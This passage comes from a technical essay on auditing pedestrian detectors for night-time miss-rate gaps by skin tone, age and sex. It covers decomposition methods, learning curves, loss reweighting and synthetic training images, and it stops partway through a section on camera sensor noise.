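Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly in both groups. Someone with a 70% probability of being darker-skinned would count as 0.7 of a person in that group and 0.3 in the other, so nobody would be excluded as "unknown". In large samples, the result is correct if the detector is equally likely to miss people from either group who have the same proxies. If it misses darker-skinned people more often even among equally ambiguous figures, the method understates the gap. The probabilities also have to be accurate,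 and two votes out of three do not necessarily mean a probability of two thirds.

### Getting the label from somewhere else

The alternative is to determine each person's group without using the dark image. In a staged test, researchers recruit people, record their group in advance and have them walk past the camera at set distances under chosen lighting. Even people who are invisible in the image stay in the sample. Simulated pedestrians, such as those Pathiraja and colleagues used, have the same advantage because the experimenter assigns their skin tone.

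Howard and colleagues' work with volunteers shows how to collect such labels, but also the limits of self-reports. Self-reported Fitzpatrick skin type explained 48% of the variation in meter readings of skin tone, while self-reported race explained 72%. A meter reading taken indoors would be a better measure of skin tone than either. Staged tests rely on the volunteers' clothes, movements and positions resembling those of real pedestrians. They also tend to involve few people, and filming the same people repeatedly can't make up for that.

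In video from real streets, annotators can sometimes judge a pedestrian's skin tone as the person passes under a lamp, then apply that label to earlier, darker frames. This assumes that the tracking software follows the same person throughout. People who never reach a lamp remain unlabelled, so the audit would still leave out a larger share of pedestrians on badly lit streets than on well-lit ones.

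A second sensor can help find people whom annotators overlook. In *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection*, Bouzoulas, Alamikkotervo and Ojala (2025) detected people in infrared images, where warm bodies stand out, and copied the bounding boxes to the aligned colour images. The infrared detector with the highest recall found 74% of the people whom human annotators had marked, or 53% at a higher confidence threshold.

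Bouzoulas and colleagues wanted training data, and detectors trained on the automatic boxes mostly did better than those trained on boxes drawn by humans. They suggest this may be because the infrared detector left out people who were barely visible or heavily occluded. In an audit, the same omission would bias the miss rate, so a human would have to check the infrared images. Infrared can supply the ground-truth box, but it shows heat rather than skin colour, so the group label still has to come from a brighter frame or from the person.

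An audit restricted to people with group labels can understate the gap in error rates at night if annotators left dimly lit darker-skinned people unlabelled, and overstate it if they mistook dimly lit lighter-skinned people for darker-skinned ones. Relabelling the same pedestrians from brighter frames should widen the measured gap in the first case and narrow it in the second.

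## Separating the effect of the scene from the effect of the group

Even an audit with a correct group label for every pedestrian would not show how much of a gap comes from the people and how much from the scenes they appear in. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for separating the two. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently introduced a regression version in 1973 to study differences in pay.

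### Splitting the gap into two parts

Suppose an auditor sorts pedestrians by condition, for example into day and night. A group's overall miss rate is then a weighted average of its miss rates in the separate conditions:

miss rate of group g = Σ s_g(c) · m_g(c)

where s_g(c) is the share of group g that appears in condition c, and m_g(c) is the group's miss rate there. Let group 1 be the one thought to be disadvantaged and group 0 the comparison group. Adding and subtracting Σ s₁(c) · m₀(c), which is the miss rate group 1 would have if the detector found its members as easily as those of group 0 in every condition, gives

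gap = Σ [s₁(c) − s₀(c)] · m₀(c) + Σ s₁(c) · [m₁(c) − m₀(c)]

The sum on the left is the composition part, which arises because the groups appear in different conditions. The sum on the right is the like-for-like part, which remains when the auditor compares the groups in the same conditions.

| | Share at night | Miss rate by day | Miss rate at night | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 20% | 5% | 20% | 8.0% |
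| Group 1 | 30% | 5% | 22% | 10.1% |

In this example the gap is 2.1 percentage points. At night, 30% of group 1 appears, compared with 20% of group 0. Group 0's miss rate is 15 points higher at night than by day, so the composition part of the gap is 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 points. The miss rate at night is also 2 points higher for group 1 than for group 0, so the like-for-like part is 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 points.

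The split depends on which group is the reference. Using group 1's miss rates for the composition part and group 0's shares for the like-for-like part gives 0.10 × 17 = 1.7 points and 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 points. The 0.2 points that move from one part to the other when the reference changes come from the combination of extra people at night and extra misses there, so there is no more reason to assign them to one part than to the other. Kitagawa divided them equally, which gives 1.6 points for composition and 0.5 for like-for-like.

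In BDD100K, 15.1% of the people in each skin-tone group appear at night, so the composition part for day and night is practically zero. The mix of day and night scenes therefore can't explain the small overall gap or hide a larger one, though differences in distance or street lighting still could.

The choice of reference group can also change the sign of a part. Suppose a detector's miss rate for group 1 is one percentage point higher than for group 0 by day and three points lower at night, with the same shares as before. Weighting by group 0's shares gives a like-for-like part of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points, while weighting by group 1's shares gives 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points.

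*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) reports such reversals in intensive care records. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the hospital death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of this gap. With men as the reference, they accounted for −0.7 points, so men appeared to have arrived in slightly better condition, although the figure was not statistically significant. Across 139 subsets of the data, switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one part of the gap in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a large pretrained model. More flexible models therefore do not solve the problem, and Quintero and colleagues advise reporting the results with each group as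 the reference.

### Conditions that only one group meets

The formula needs a miss rate for both groups in every condition, but sometimes one is unavailable. The percentages Li and colleagues report imply that only about 3 of the 190 children in their BDD100K images appear at night. A regression would still produce an age gap for the night images by assuming that daytime patterns hold at night, but almost no data would support that estimate.

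Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, restrict the like-for-like comparison to conditions that both populations meet. They wanted to explain why models do worse in use than in training, but the method also works for two groups of pedestrians. It constructs a shared mix of conditions and goes from one group to the other in three steps:

- group 0's miss rate in the shared mix minus its actual miss rate (composition)
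- group 1's miss rate in the shared mix minus group 0's (like-for-like)
- group 1's actual miss rate minus its miss rate in the shared mix (composition)

Suppose 80% of group 0 appears by day and 20% on lit streets at night, while 60% of group 1 appears by day, 20% on lit streets at night and 20% on unlit roads, where nobody from group 0 walks. The detector misses 5% of each group by day. On lit streets at night, it misses 20% of group 0 and 22% of group 1, and on unlit roads it misses 40% of group 1. The overall miss rates are 8.0% for group 0 and 15.4% for group 1.

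One of the shared mixes that Cai and colleagues suggest gives each condition the smaller of its shares in the two groups, then rescales the result to add up to 100%. Here the mix is 75% day and 25% lit streets, and the three steps are 0.75, 0.5 and 6.15 points. Most of the 7.4-point gap comes from the unlit roads, and the data don't show how often the detector would miss pedestrians from group 0 there.

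Cai and colleagues prefer to weight each condition x in proportion to p(x)q(x) ÷ (p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are its frequencies in the two groups. To estimate the weights, they train a classifier to predict a person's group from the conditions, and the people whose group it can't predict count most. The classifier lets them account for many conditions at once, including continuous ones such as distance.

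An auditor may also want to know which conditions contribute most to a gap. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) splits a gap into stages and scores the individual variables in the later stages, with confidence intervals. In a pedestrian audit, the first stage could be the city and the time of day. The next could be distance, occlusion and posture within each city and time, and the last could be whatever these variables do not explain.

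One of their tests used a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general but 53% for those with heart failure. Nearly every recorded variable differed significantly between the two populations, but two diagnoses had the highest scores, and most of the other variables contributed little or nothing to the gap. Similarly, a study showing that women carry more bags than men would not show that bags affect detection. Scores for single variables also need more caution than the overall split, because standard ways of calculating them can attribute a difference to the wrong source, according to *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025).

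### Which conditions belong in the comparison

No formula determines which conditions an auditor should adjust for, and the choice can decide the result. A detector receives pixels without group labels, so it always produces the same boxes for identical images. If an audit matched people on everything visible in the image, including their height and the brightness of their skin, the like-for-like part of the gap would be zero for every detector.

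In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show more generally that even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups whose data differ, so a raw gap does not prove that the developers built the model badly. They also propose an adjusted test, which compares a group's results with those of the whole population after reweighting the population to match the group's conditions. A uniformly bad model can pass this test, so they recommend using the test alongside the ordinary group results. Both kinds of result can mislead if the sample selectively leaves people out, as when pedestrians are too dim to label.

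Suppose a detector misses 40% of people less than 80 pixels tall, and better training would reduce this to 10%. An audit that adjusts for bounding-box height would find no gap between children and adults, although children would account for most of the avoidable misses.

In a pedestrian detection audit, a confounder is a circumstance that differs between the groups and affects detection but is not part of what defines the groups, such as distance from the camera. A mediator is a factor through which group membership affects detection, such as height when children are compared with adults. Adjusting for confounders makes the comparison less distorted, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect the audit is meant to measure.

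The line between scene and group is not always clear. Being a child makes a person less likely to be outdoors late at night, so time of day is arguably a mediator of the effect of age. For a pedestrian detector, it helps to imagine replacing one person with a member of the other group at the same place and time. The street lamps, the distance and the parked cars stay the same, while height changes. Clothing and gait are harder to classify because they come with the person but are not fixed by age or sex.

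### Children and adults

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, compared 33 detectors, most of them designs that predate deep learning, on photographs of people in streets and other urban settings. Of the 589 boxes, 7% contained children, or about 41. The 24 best detectors all missed children more often than adults, as did 27 of the full 33. The average gap was about 4 percentage points for all detectors and 7 for the best 24. (The paper prints "0.04 percentage points", but the ratios beside it show that the figures are fractions.)

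The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.043), but the test treated the detectors as independent even though they all processed the same 41 or so children. The most accurate detector had one of the largest disparities, with a miss rate for children almost twice that for adults. It still missed fewer children than the next-best detector, so choosing the detector with the smaller gap would have meant missing more children.

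Li and colleagues found a much larger gap. The table shows their results averaged over eight detectors. A plus sign means the detectors missed children or women more often.

| | Day | Night | Day and night together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, children | 41.3% | 63.2% | 43.9% |
| Miss rate, adults | 18.8% | 37.7% | 23.8% |
| Age gap (points) | +22.5 | +25.5 | +20.1 |
| Miss rate, women | 17.3% | 36.6% | 21.5% |
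| Miss rate, men | 17.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
| Sex gap (points) | +0.1 | +3.4 | +1.2 |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The same was true in 30 of the 32 pairings of a detector with one of the four image collections, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the sample has only 591 children. The gaps by skin tone and sex are far smaller and less consistent.

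The combined age gap of 20.1 points is smaller than both the daytime gap and the night-time gap because a smaller share of children than adults appears at night. The percentages imply that only 71 of the 591 children (12%) do, compared with about 26% of the adults, so difficult night-time images raise the adults' overall miss rate more. This difference in composition contributes −2.7 points to the combined gap with adults' miss rates as the reference, and −3.1 points with children's. Adjusting for darkness therefore increases the age gap to 22.8 or 23.2 points, respectively.

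Whether darkness itself widens the gap is much less certain. Li and colleagues call the increase from day to night statistically significant, but their z-test compares two miss rates, not two gaps. The night data include only 71 children, so the 3-point increase has a 95% interval of up to about plus or minus 11 points. The results also differ between the two kinds of detector. The average gap rose from 25.2 to 33.4 points for the four general detectors but fell from 19.7 to 17.6 for the four specialised ones. The specialised detectors missed between 50% and 73% of adults at night, which left less room for a gap. The detectors missed children 2.2 times as often as adults by day and 1.7 times as often at night, so the disparity shrank as a ratio.

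Li and colleagues also checked whether the small number of children could have produced the age gap. They removed up to 80% of the adults at random, and the gap hardly changed. This is expected because random removal doesn't change the mix of conditions among the adults, so the check can't show how much of the gap those conditions explain.

The most obvious explanation for the gap between children and adults is that children appear smaller in the image. Li and colleagues show that the bounding boxes of children and of undetected pedestrians both tend to be small, with none taller than 400 pixels or wider than 200. This fits the explanation but does not show how much of the gap would remain between children and adults with boxes of the same height.

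Brandão suggested posture as another possible cause, since children often run, play or bend down. The posture results from Khoshkdahan and colleagues only partly support this. Their detectors found people in mid-stride more easily, so running should make a child easier to detect. The study had no separate category for crouching or bending to the ground, which might make a child harder to detect.

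### Whether to adjust for a child's size

A person's height in the image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera. A child 1.2 metres tall and 20 metres away has the same height in pixels as an adult 1.8 metres tall and 30 metres away. Comparing boxes of equal height therefore means comparing children with adults who are 50% farther away.

If the gap between children and adults disappears when their bounding boxes are the same height, the detector misses children more often because they occupy fewer pixels, and a sharper camera should help them most. If the gap remains, it must have another cause, perhaps children's proportions or how few of them appear in the training images. One could also argue that a detector that finds children and adults equally often when both are 80 pixels tall is responding to size rather than age, and would miss a short adult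 just as readily.

A car 20 metres from a pedestrian has the same distance in which to stop whether the pedestrian is a child or an adult. An audit that adjusts for size could report equal performance for a detector that finds the adult in time and misses the child. To judge safety, auditors should compare children and adults at the same distance without adjusting for size, because being small is part of being a child and being far from the car is not. Comparing them at equal box height can help diagnose the cause of a gap, but the result should not be presented as the risk to children.

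The published figures match neither comparison. Both Brandão and Li and colleagues used the "reasonable" subset, which excludes pedestrians who appear small in the image. If a camera shows a 1.8-metre adult as 50 pixels tall at 60 metres, a 1.2-metre child reaches that height only at 40 metres. With a 50-pixel cutoff, the subset would therefore include the adult but not the child between 40 and 60 metres. Distant people are harder to detect, so this raises the adults' miss rate while leaving out the children most likely to be missed. The gap at equal distance is probably larger than the one reported.

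In a simulator, researchers can control distance directly. In the experiments by Pathiraja and colleagues, the detector did worse on figures with small bodies, including children. In clear weather, the largest difference in average recall between body sizes was 9.5 points, twice the largest difference between male and female figures. Both differences roughly halved in the thickest fog, where the detector did worse on everyone. (These averages include strict overlap requirements, so they partly measure how well the boxes fit.)

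Pathiraja and colleagues also report that body size made no difference to the detector's confidence for pedestrians close to the car. However, they appear to have sorted pedestrians into "closer" and "farther" by the area of their bounding boxes. If so, the children in the "closer" class stood nearer to the car than the adults did, and the comparison had already adjusted for size.

### Women and men after dark

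The eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed women and men almost equally often by day. At night, all eight missed women more often, by an average of 3.4 points, and the difference was significant for six. The detectors Brandão tested missed women about one point more often on average, but the difference was not significant.

The percentages imply that Li and colleagues had 1,702 men and 1,583 women at night, far more than the 119 darker-skinned people or the 71 children. The gap between men and women grew by 3.3 points from day to night, with a 95% interval of at most plus or minus 2.9 points if the results for different people are independent. People in the same image share its lighting, so the true interval is somewhat wider. Still, this is better evidence that darkness causes a gap than the study's results on skin tone or age.

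Because the gap is almost zero by day, any explanation has to involve something that changes after dark. Women are shorter than men on average, but this could explain the gap only if height affects detection more in the dark. The same applies to hairstyles and body shape.

Differences between the image collections do not seem to explain the gap between women and men at night. In the night images, 83% of the women but only 74% of the men come from EuroCity, and the rest come from BDD100K. The BDD100K images seem to be harder, since the detectors missed about 46% of the people with skin-tone labels in them at night, compared with 33% of all men with sex labels. Because more of the men come from the harder collection, the mix probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. In the EuroCity night images alone, seven of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often. However, those images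 come from several European cities, and Li and colleagues do not report the gap for each city. If the women in the sample were concentrated in cities with poorer street lighting, that would produce a gap.

Posture might also explain the gap. Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not label sex, but we can use their measurements to calculate how much women's and men's postures would have to differ to produce it. The composition part for a single characteristic is the difference in how common it is between the two groups, multiplied by its effect on the miss rate. To produce a 3.4-point gap by itself, a characteristic that raises the miss rate by 6.8 points would have to be 50 percentage points more common among women. The table gives the results of the same calculation for four characteristics, using average effects over eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

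| Characteristic | Effect on miss rate (points) | Extra share of women needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs together, not apart or bent | 6.8 | 50 |
| Straight elbows, not bent | 4.9 | 69 |
| Seen from the side, not from behind | 6.3 | 53 |
| A hidden ankle, knee or hip | 21.1 | 16 |

The effects were of similar size when Khoshkdahan and colleagues kept only people more than 110 pixels tall, so small boxes alone do not explain them. Differences of 50 points or more between women's and men's postures on the same streets are implausible. Several smaller differences could add up, however, and the effects may be stronger at night or in other detectors. For YOLOv12-X, leg position had an effect of 12.1 points, which would still require a difference of 28 points between women and men.

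Hidden legs are a more serious possibility because hiding them has by far the largest effect on the miss rate. Hiding an upper-body joint raised the miss rate by 12.2 points on average, and hiding part of the head raised it by only 4.7. Li and colleagues included only people with little or nothing in front of them, which limits the role of parked cars and crowds. But a long skirt or coat can also hide the outline of the legs, and a dark one may hide it more completely at night. Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not examine clothing separately, so this remains a guess.

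Clothing is probably the best candidate explanation, because a dark coat that stands out by day can be hard to see at night. If women in the sample wore darker clothes than men, that alone might produce a gap only after dark, but nobody has labelled clothing colour in these images. Pathiraja and colleagues compared simulated figures in similar clothes and found that sex made little difference to detection. This is what one would expect if clothing were responsible, but their main experiments used fog, not darkness, and they say they had no data on the same person in different clothes.

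Li and colleagues also did not measure distance, though they could estimate it from the height of the boxes. If women walked farther from the road after dark, their boxes would be shorter relative to men's at night than by day.

The labels may also contribute, if annotators tended to label indistinct figures as women. Women make up 49% of the people with sex labels in the EuroCity daytime images and 51% in the night-time ones. This small increase is consistent with such a tendency but could easily have other causes.

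About 22% of the women but 19% of the men appear at night, which accounts for 0.4 or 0.5 points of the combined 1.2-point gap, depending on the reference group. This difference can't explain the gap within the night-time images. To explain that gap, an auditor would need to record each pedestrian's distance, the light falling on them, their clothing and the city, and then compare women and men in the same conditions.

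Comparing pedestrians in similar conditions should remove part of any raw night-time gap. How much remains will depend on which adjustments the auditor can justify. Adjusting for distance and street lighting is easy to defend, but adjusting for clothing is harder. If dark coats explain the whole sex gap, an audit that adjusts for them will show no difference, even though the detectors still miss more women than men at night.

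## Whether more training data from the smaller group closes the gap

If error rates still differ between groups in the same conditions, the cause may be how the detector was trained. The usual explanation is that the training images showed too few people from the group with the higher error rate, and the usual proposal is to collect more images of that group. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) worked out when this can succeed.

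### Bias, variance and noise

Imagine training the same kind of detector many times, each time on a different random sample of street images. The resulting detectors will agree about most pedestrians but not all of them. The method compares these detectors with the best one that anyone could build for the same images, and splits a group's miss rate into three parts:

- noise (N): misses that even the best possible detector would make, because the image doesn't contain enough information
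- bias (B): misses of people whom the best possible detector would find but most of the trained detectors don't
- variance (V): misses of people whom most of the trained detectors find but some don't, depending on their training sample

(If a detector happens to find someone whom most of the others wrongly miss, this counts as negative variance.) With group 1 as the disadvantaged group, the miss-rate gap is a sum of differences:

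gap = (N₁ − N₀) + (B₁ − B₀) + (V₁ − V₀)

For example, a detector might miss 12% of darker-skinned people (4 points from noise, 3 from bias and 5 from variance) and 8% of lighter-skinned people (3 from noise, 3 from bias and 2 from variance). Noise then accounts for 1 point of the 4-point gap, and variance for the other 3.

More training examples would help if the gap comes from a difference in variance, because they reduce variance. If it comes from a difference in bias, developers need a better type of model, because the existing type can't fit both groups well however many images it learns from. If it comes from a difference in noise, they need better measurements, such as those from a more sensitive camera or a second sensor. Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that when noise differs between groups, a model without additional information can have an average gap of zero only by doing worse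 than it could for at least one group.

In pedestrian detection, the noise also depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. If 100 dark patches look exactly alike and 20 of them contain a person, no amount of training will let a detector tell which 20. It can mark all 100 and cause 80 false alarms, or mark none and miss 20 people.

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how the error rate falls as the training set grows. For many kinds of model, it roughly follows a power law, which can differ between groups:

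miss rate of group g = α_g · n^(−β_g) + δ_g

Here n is the number of training examples from the group, and α_g and β_g determine how high the curve starts and how fast it falls. The floor, δ_g, is the miss rate that would remain even with unlimited data from the group.

Suppose a detector is trained on 1,600 lighter-skinned and 400 darker-skinned people, and in a test it misses 9% of lighter-skinned people and 14% of darker-skinned people. The lighter-skinned group's miss rate is 4 + 200/√n percent, where n is the number of people from that group in the training data. The darker-skinned group's miss rate could follow the same formula or 7 + 140/√n percent, since both give 14% at n = 400. The table shows both possibilities.

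| Training examples from the group | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned, same floor | Darker-skinned, higher floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 14.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| 1,600 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| 10,000 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| 160,000 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 7.4% |

If both groups have the same error floor (the error rate that remains however much training data is added), adding 1,200 darker-skinned people to the training data closes the gap. If the darker-skinned group has a higher floor, the same addition reduces the gap from 5 points to 1.5. Adding data equally for both groups after that widens the gap again, towards 3 points, although the detector keeps improving for everyone.

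The curves for the two cases are hard to tell apart early on. By the sample-size formula used earlier for audits, distinguishing 9% from 10.5% takes about 6,100 test pedestrians from each group. Finding the floor is harder still, because it requires extrapolating from training sets much smaller than the ones that would reach it. Even knowing the floor would not show how much of it is noise and how much is bias. But if a different type of detector has a lower floor on the same images, at least part of the original floor was bias.

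Chen, Johansson and Sontag fitted such curves to a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in false-negative rates between women and men fell by 40%. The fitted curves implied that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

These curves treat each group as if it learned only from its own examples, but a detector that has seen many lighter-skinned people already knows a good deal about legs and shoulders. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore add a term for the total number of examples, n, to the one for the group's own examples, n_g:

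error of group g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

If σ_g is near zero, examples from any group are equally useful, and if τ_g is near zero, only the group's own examples help. In the experiments, the group's own examples and those from other groups both mattered for predicting book ratings from reviews, but almost only the group's own examples mattered for a task with pictures of animals and vehicles. The estimated floors were unreliable. For reviews of fantasy books, the estimate was practically zero, with a standard deviation of 0.72 stars.

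The formula also implies that over-representing the smaller group in the training data can lower the average error across all pedestrians. If a group makes up 20% of pedestrians, and σ and p are the same for both groups, with p = 0.5, average error is lowest when that group makes up about 28% of the training set.

### Few examples and little weight

A detector can perform worse on a small group for two reasons, and people often describe both as "too little data". First, with few examples, what a detector learns about the group's appearance is uncertain and depends on who happened to be photographed. Second, training usually minimises a loss summed over everyone, so a small group has little influence on the result. Wilson and colleagues point out that the second problem comes from the design of the loss, not from a lack of information.

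If only the labelled people in their training images counted, 22% of whom are darker-skinned, the average loss would be

0.78 × average loss for lighter-skinned people + 0.22 × average loss for darker-skinned people

If the training data contain more than three times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, a change to the network that lowers the average loss for lighter-skinned people by 0.01 and raises it for darker-skinned people by 0.03 would still reduce the total loss. Giving darker-skinned people enough extra weight would prevent this. But it would not add any new people to the training data, so it can't replace the information that a larger sample would provide.

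Wilson and colleagues tested this by training a Faster R-CNN ten times at each of five weights for darker-skinned people. The weights applied to the part of the network that classifies candidate regions and adjusts their boxes, but not to the part that proposes the regions.

| Weight on darker-skinned people | AP75, lighter-skinned | AP75, darker-skinned | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 53.5% | 6.3 |
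| 2 | 60.8% | 55.7% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 63.4% | 58.3% | 5.1 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 57.3% | 5.7 |
| 10 | 62.1% | 56.3% | 5.8 |

With a weight of 3, AP75 rose by 4.8 points for darker-skinned people and 3.6 for lighter-skinned people. This reduced the difference by 1.2 points, but most of it remained. Both gains are too large to come from the randomness of training, but the reduction in the difference could come from it.

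Lighter-skinned people benefited, possibly because the extra weight made large, clearly visible people count for more relative to the background, which would help the detector place boxes around anyone.

The paper describes a weight of 1 as unweighted, but its printed formula divides each group's loss by the group's size, which would already give the groups equal total influence. Either way, darker-skinned people had more total influence than lighter-skinned people at weights of 5 and 10, and the AP75 gap was still nearly 6 points. Low weight in the loss therefore explains little of the gap in this detector. The remaining possible explanations are too few examples of darker-skinned people, a limitation of the model, or the drawing conventions and luggage discussed earlier.

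Rolf and colleagues also found that weighting helped most when a group made up a tiny share of the training set, but that it helped less than a better mix of examples would have. Weighting made little difference on two of their five datasets and increased the error on a third.

### Leaving a group out

Removing a group from the training images shows how much its examples contribute. *WIDER-FAIR* describes such an experiment for face detection with YOLOv5. The researchers left out Asian, Black and Indian faces in turn, but never White faces, even though about 71% of the dataset's images show White people. They used the same number of training images and the same test images each time. Disparity is again the standard deviation of recall, measured in percentage points.

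| Left out of training | Recall, Asian | Recall, Black | Recall, Indian | Recall, White | Disparity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian faces | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% | 2.5 |
| Black faces | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% | 3.3 |
| Indian faces | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% | 2.1 |

The disparity was 2.4 points when the training data included all groups, and leaving out Black faces was the only exclusion that widened it noticeably. With Black faces left out, recall for them was 2 to 3 points lower than when another group was left out. The detector did just as well on Asian faces when trained without them, and the same was true of Indian faces.

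Training examples of Black faces matter, but their absence explains less than half of the gap. When the training set had no Black faces, recall was 6.5 points lower for Black faces than for White faces. When it included Black faces but no Asian faces, the gap was still 3.8 points. Black faces' small share of the training set can't be the whole explanation, because Asian and Indian faces were also rare and the detector found them more often than White faces. These differences come from three training runs and one annotator's labels.

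A smaller disparity is not always an improvement. In the same study, leaving out women's faces reduced the disparity between the sexes from 1.5 to 0.7 points, because recall for women fell from 76.0% to 74.5% while recall for men hardly changed.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, propose a reason why extra examples help some groups and not others. They varied a group's share of the training data from 0 to 100%, keeping the total constant, in tasks with chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. For some groups accuracy didn't change at all, even when the model had seen none of their examples in this stage of training. They could predict the effect from how far apart the groups lay in the model's internal representation, the numbers it converts an image or comment into before deciding. If two groups with the same true answer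 have nearly the same representation, examples from one can substitute for examples from the other.

Differences in how images were made usually separated the groups more than demographic differences did. In two large X-ray models, balancing the training data by view or procedure type raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. If pedestrian detectors behave similarly, balancing day and night images could matter more than balancing skin tones. However, the experiments covered only yes-or-no classification, not detection.

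Results for a newer detector also suggest that unbalanced training data need not produce a gap. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports no significant bias in YOLO11's recall by perceived gender, ethnicity or skin tone, even though the detector was trained on MS COCO, in which earlier research had found considerable bias. The test used general photographs of people, including images from FACET, and did not examine performance in low light.

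### Training images from the night

Training data contain few examples of darker-skinned people at night because both night scenes and darker-skinned people are relatively scarce. In the BDD100K training images, they make up only 119 of the 3,513 labelled people, or 3.4%. For these 119 to have as much total weight as the 2,313 lighter-skinned people seen by day, each would have to be weighted about 19 times as heavily. The detector might then learn details of those particular examples, such as coats and street corners, instead of features that generalize to other people.

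How much a shortage of training images from one group matters depends on what the detector can learn from images of other people. Daytime images are a poor substitute for night-time ones. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) compares detectors trained on equally large sets of day and night images. On night-time test images, the log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over nine levels of false alarms, was 33.4% for the detector trained on day images and 18.6% for the one trained on night images. Nobody seems to have measured whether night-time images of lighter-skinned people can stand in for those of darker-skinned people, or images of adults for those of children.

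Synthetic images could fill gaps in the training data. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to turn labelled daytime EuroCity images into night scenes, keeping the original ground-truth boxes. Training on these images lowered one detector's log-average miss rate at night from 20% to 16%. Adding a limited number of real night images lowered it to 14%, the same as training on the full set of real night images. The synthetic images lowered a second detector's rate only from 19% to 18%.

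Applying this method to BDD100K could raise the number of darker-skinned people in night scenes from 119 to 789. Real darkness often makes people almost invisible, but the generator's training penalises changes that distort or remove a pedestrian, so the method might still leave out the most difficult cases.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report night-time miss rates by skin tone, age or sex before and after adding rebalanced or synthetic night images. *Enhancing YOLOv11n for Reliable Child Detection in Noisy Surveillance Footage* (2026) describes adding artificial children to training images, but the test counts only children, so it can't show whether the gap between children and adults narrowed. In face recognition, *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) reports that training on low-resolution images improved accuracy but did not consistently reduce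 the differences between ethnic groups.

The closest result for street images comes from *InsightBoard* (Chen and Grant, 2026), a paper about a tool for monitoring training. A YOLOX model trained on BDD100K had an average precision of 94.8% for men by day and 59.3% for women at night. After Chen and Grant adjusted a fairness penalty and added targeted training images, the gap shrank from 35 to 18 points, while overall precision fell from 85.2% to 83.1%.

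Comparing men by day with women at night mixes the effect of sex with the effect of darkness. In Li and colleagues' data, the miss rates of these two groups differ by 19.4 points, but those of men by day and men at night already differ by 16.0. Most of the gap in *InsightBoard* is therefore probably due to darkness, which affects both sexes. Chen and Grant also made both changes together and don't say whether the result for women at night rose or the result for men by day fell.

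### Where more data stops helping

A hypothetical detector misses 2 + 200/√n percent of pedestrians by day and 15 + 200/√n percent at night, where n is the number of training examples for that condition and the 2% and 15% are irreducible error. With 1,600 examples for each condition, it misses 7% by day and 20% at night. Quadrupling the data lowers these rates to 4.5% and 17.5%, which prevents over a third of the daytime misses but only an eighth of those at night. Irreducible error accounts for half of the daytime misses once there are 10,000 daytime examples, but it accounts for half of the nighttime misses with only about 180 nighttime examples.

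The real floors are unknown. In the EuroCity experiments, night-time performance was about four points worse than daytime performance with training sets of equal size. The floor may be higher at night, or detectors may only need more examples to learn from dark images. The detectors kept improving as the daytime training set grew to its full size of about 110,000 pedestrians, and *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* predicts that more data will be especially helpful at night.

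Other results suggest that more training data may do little to improve detection in the darkest images. Bouzoulas and colleagues' best low-light detector found only 37% of the labelled pedestrians. If they are right that barely visible people make poor training examples, collecting more such examples from the smaller group would not help that group.

If a gap comes partly from too few examples, adding night-time images of darker-skinned people or children should narrow it at first. As errors that more data cannot remove come to make up most of the total, the gap should settle at the difference between the groups' lowest achievable error rates. This should happen with far fewer training images in the dark than by day.

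## What cameras and other sensors record at night

Some error at night is irreducible because more training data cannot restore details that the sensor never recorded. The amount of detail lost depends on the light, the surface that reflects it and the type of sensor.

### From light to a noisy image

Each pixel of a camera collects photons during the exposure and converts them into electrons, which the camera counts. The count is proportional to the light falling on the surface, the share of it that the surface reflects, and the exposure time. As described earlier, the number of photons varies randomly by about the square root of its average. The electronics add read noise, an error of a few electrons that occurs at every reading, however dark the scene. Together these give

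signal-to-noise ratio = S ÷ √(S + r²)

where S is the average number of electrons and r is the read noise.

Suppose the read noise is 3 electrons, a light coat reflects 50% of the light, and a dark coat reflects 5%. At night, even with a longer exposure, each pixel collects only 1/500 of the light it collects by day.

| Surface | Electrons by day | Signal-to-noise ratio by day | Electrons at night | Signal-to-noise ratio at night |
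|---|---|---|---|---|
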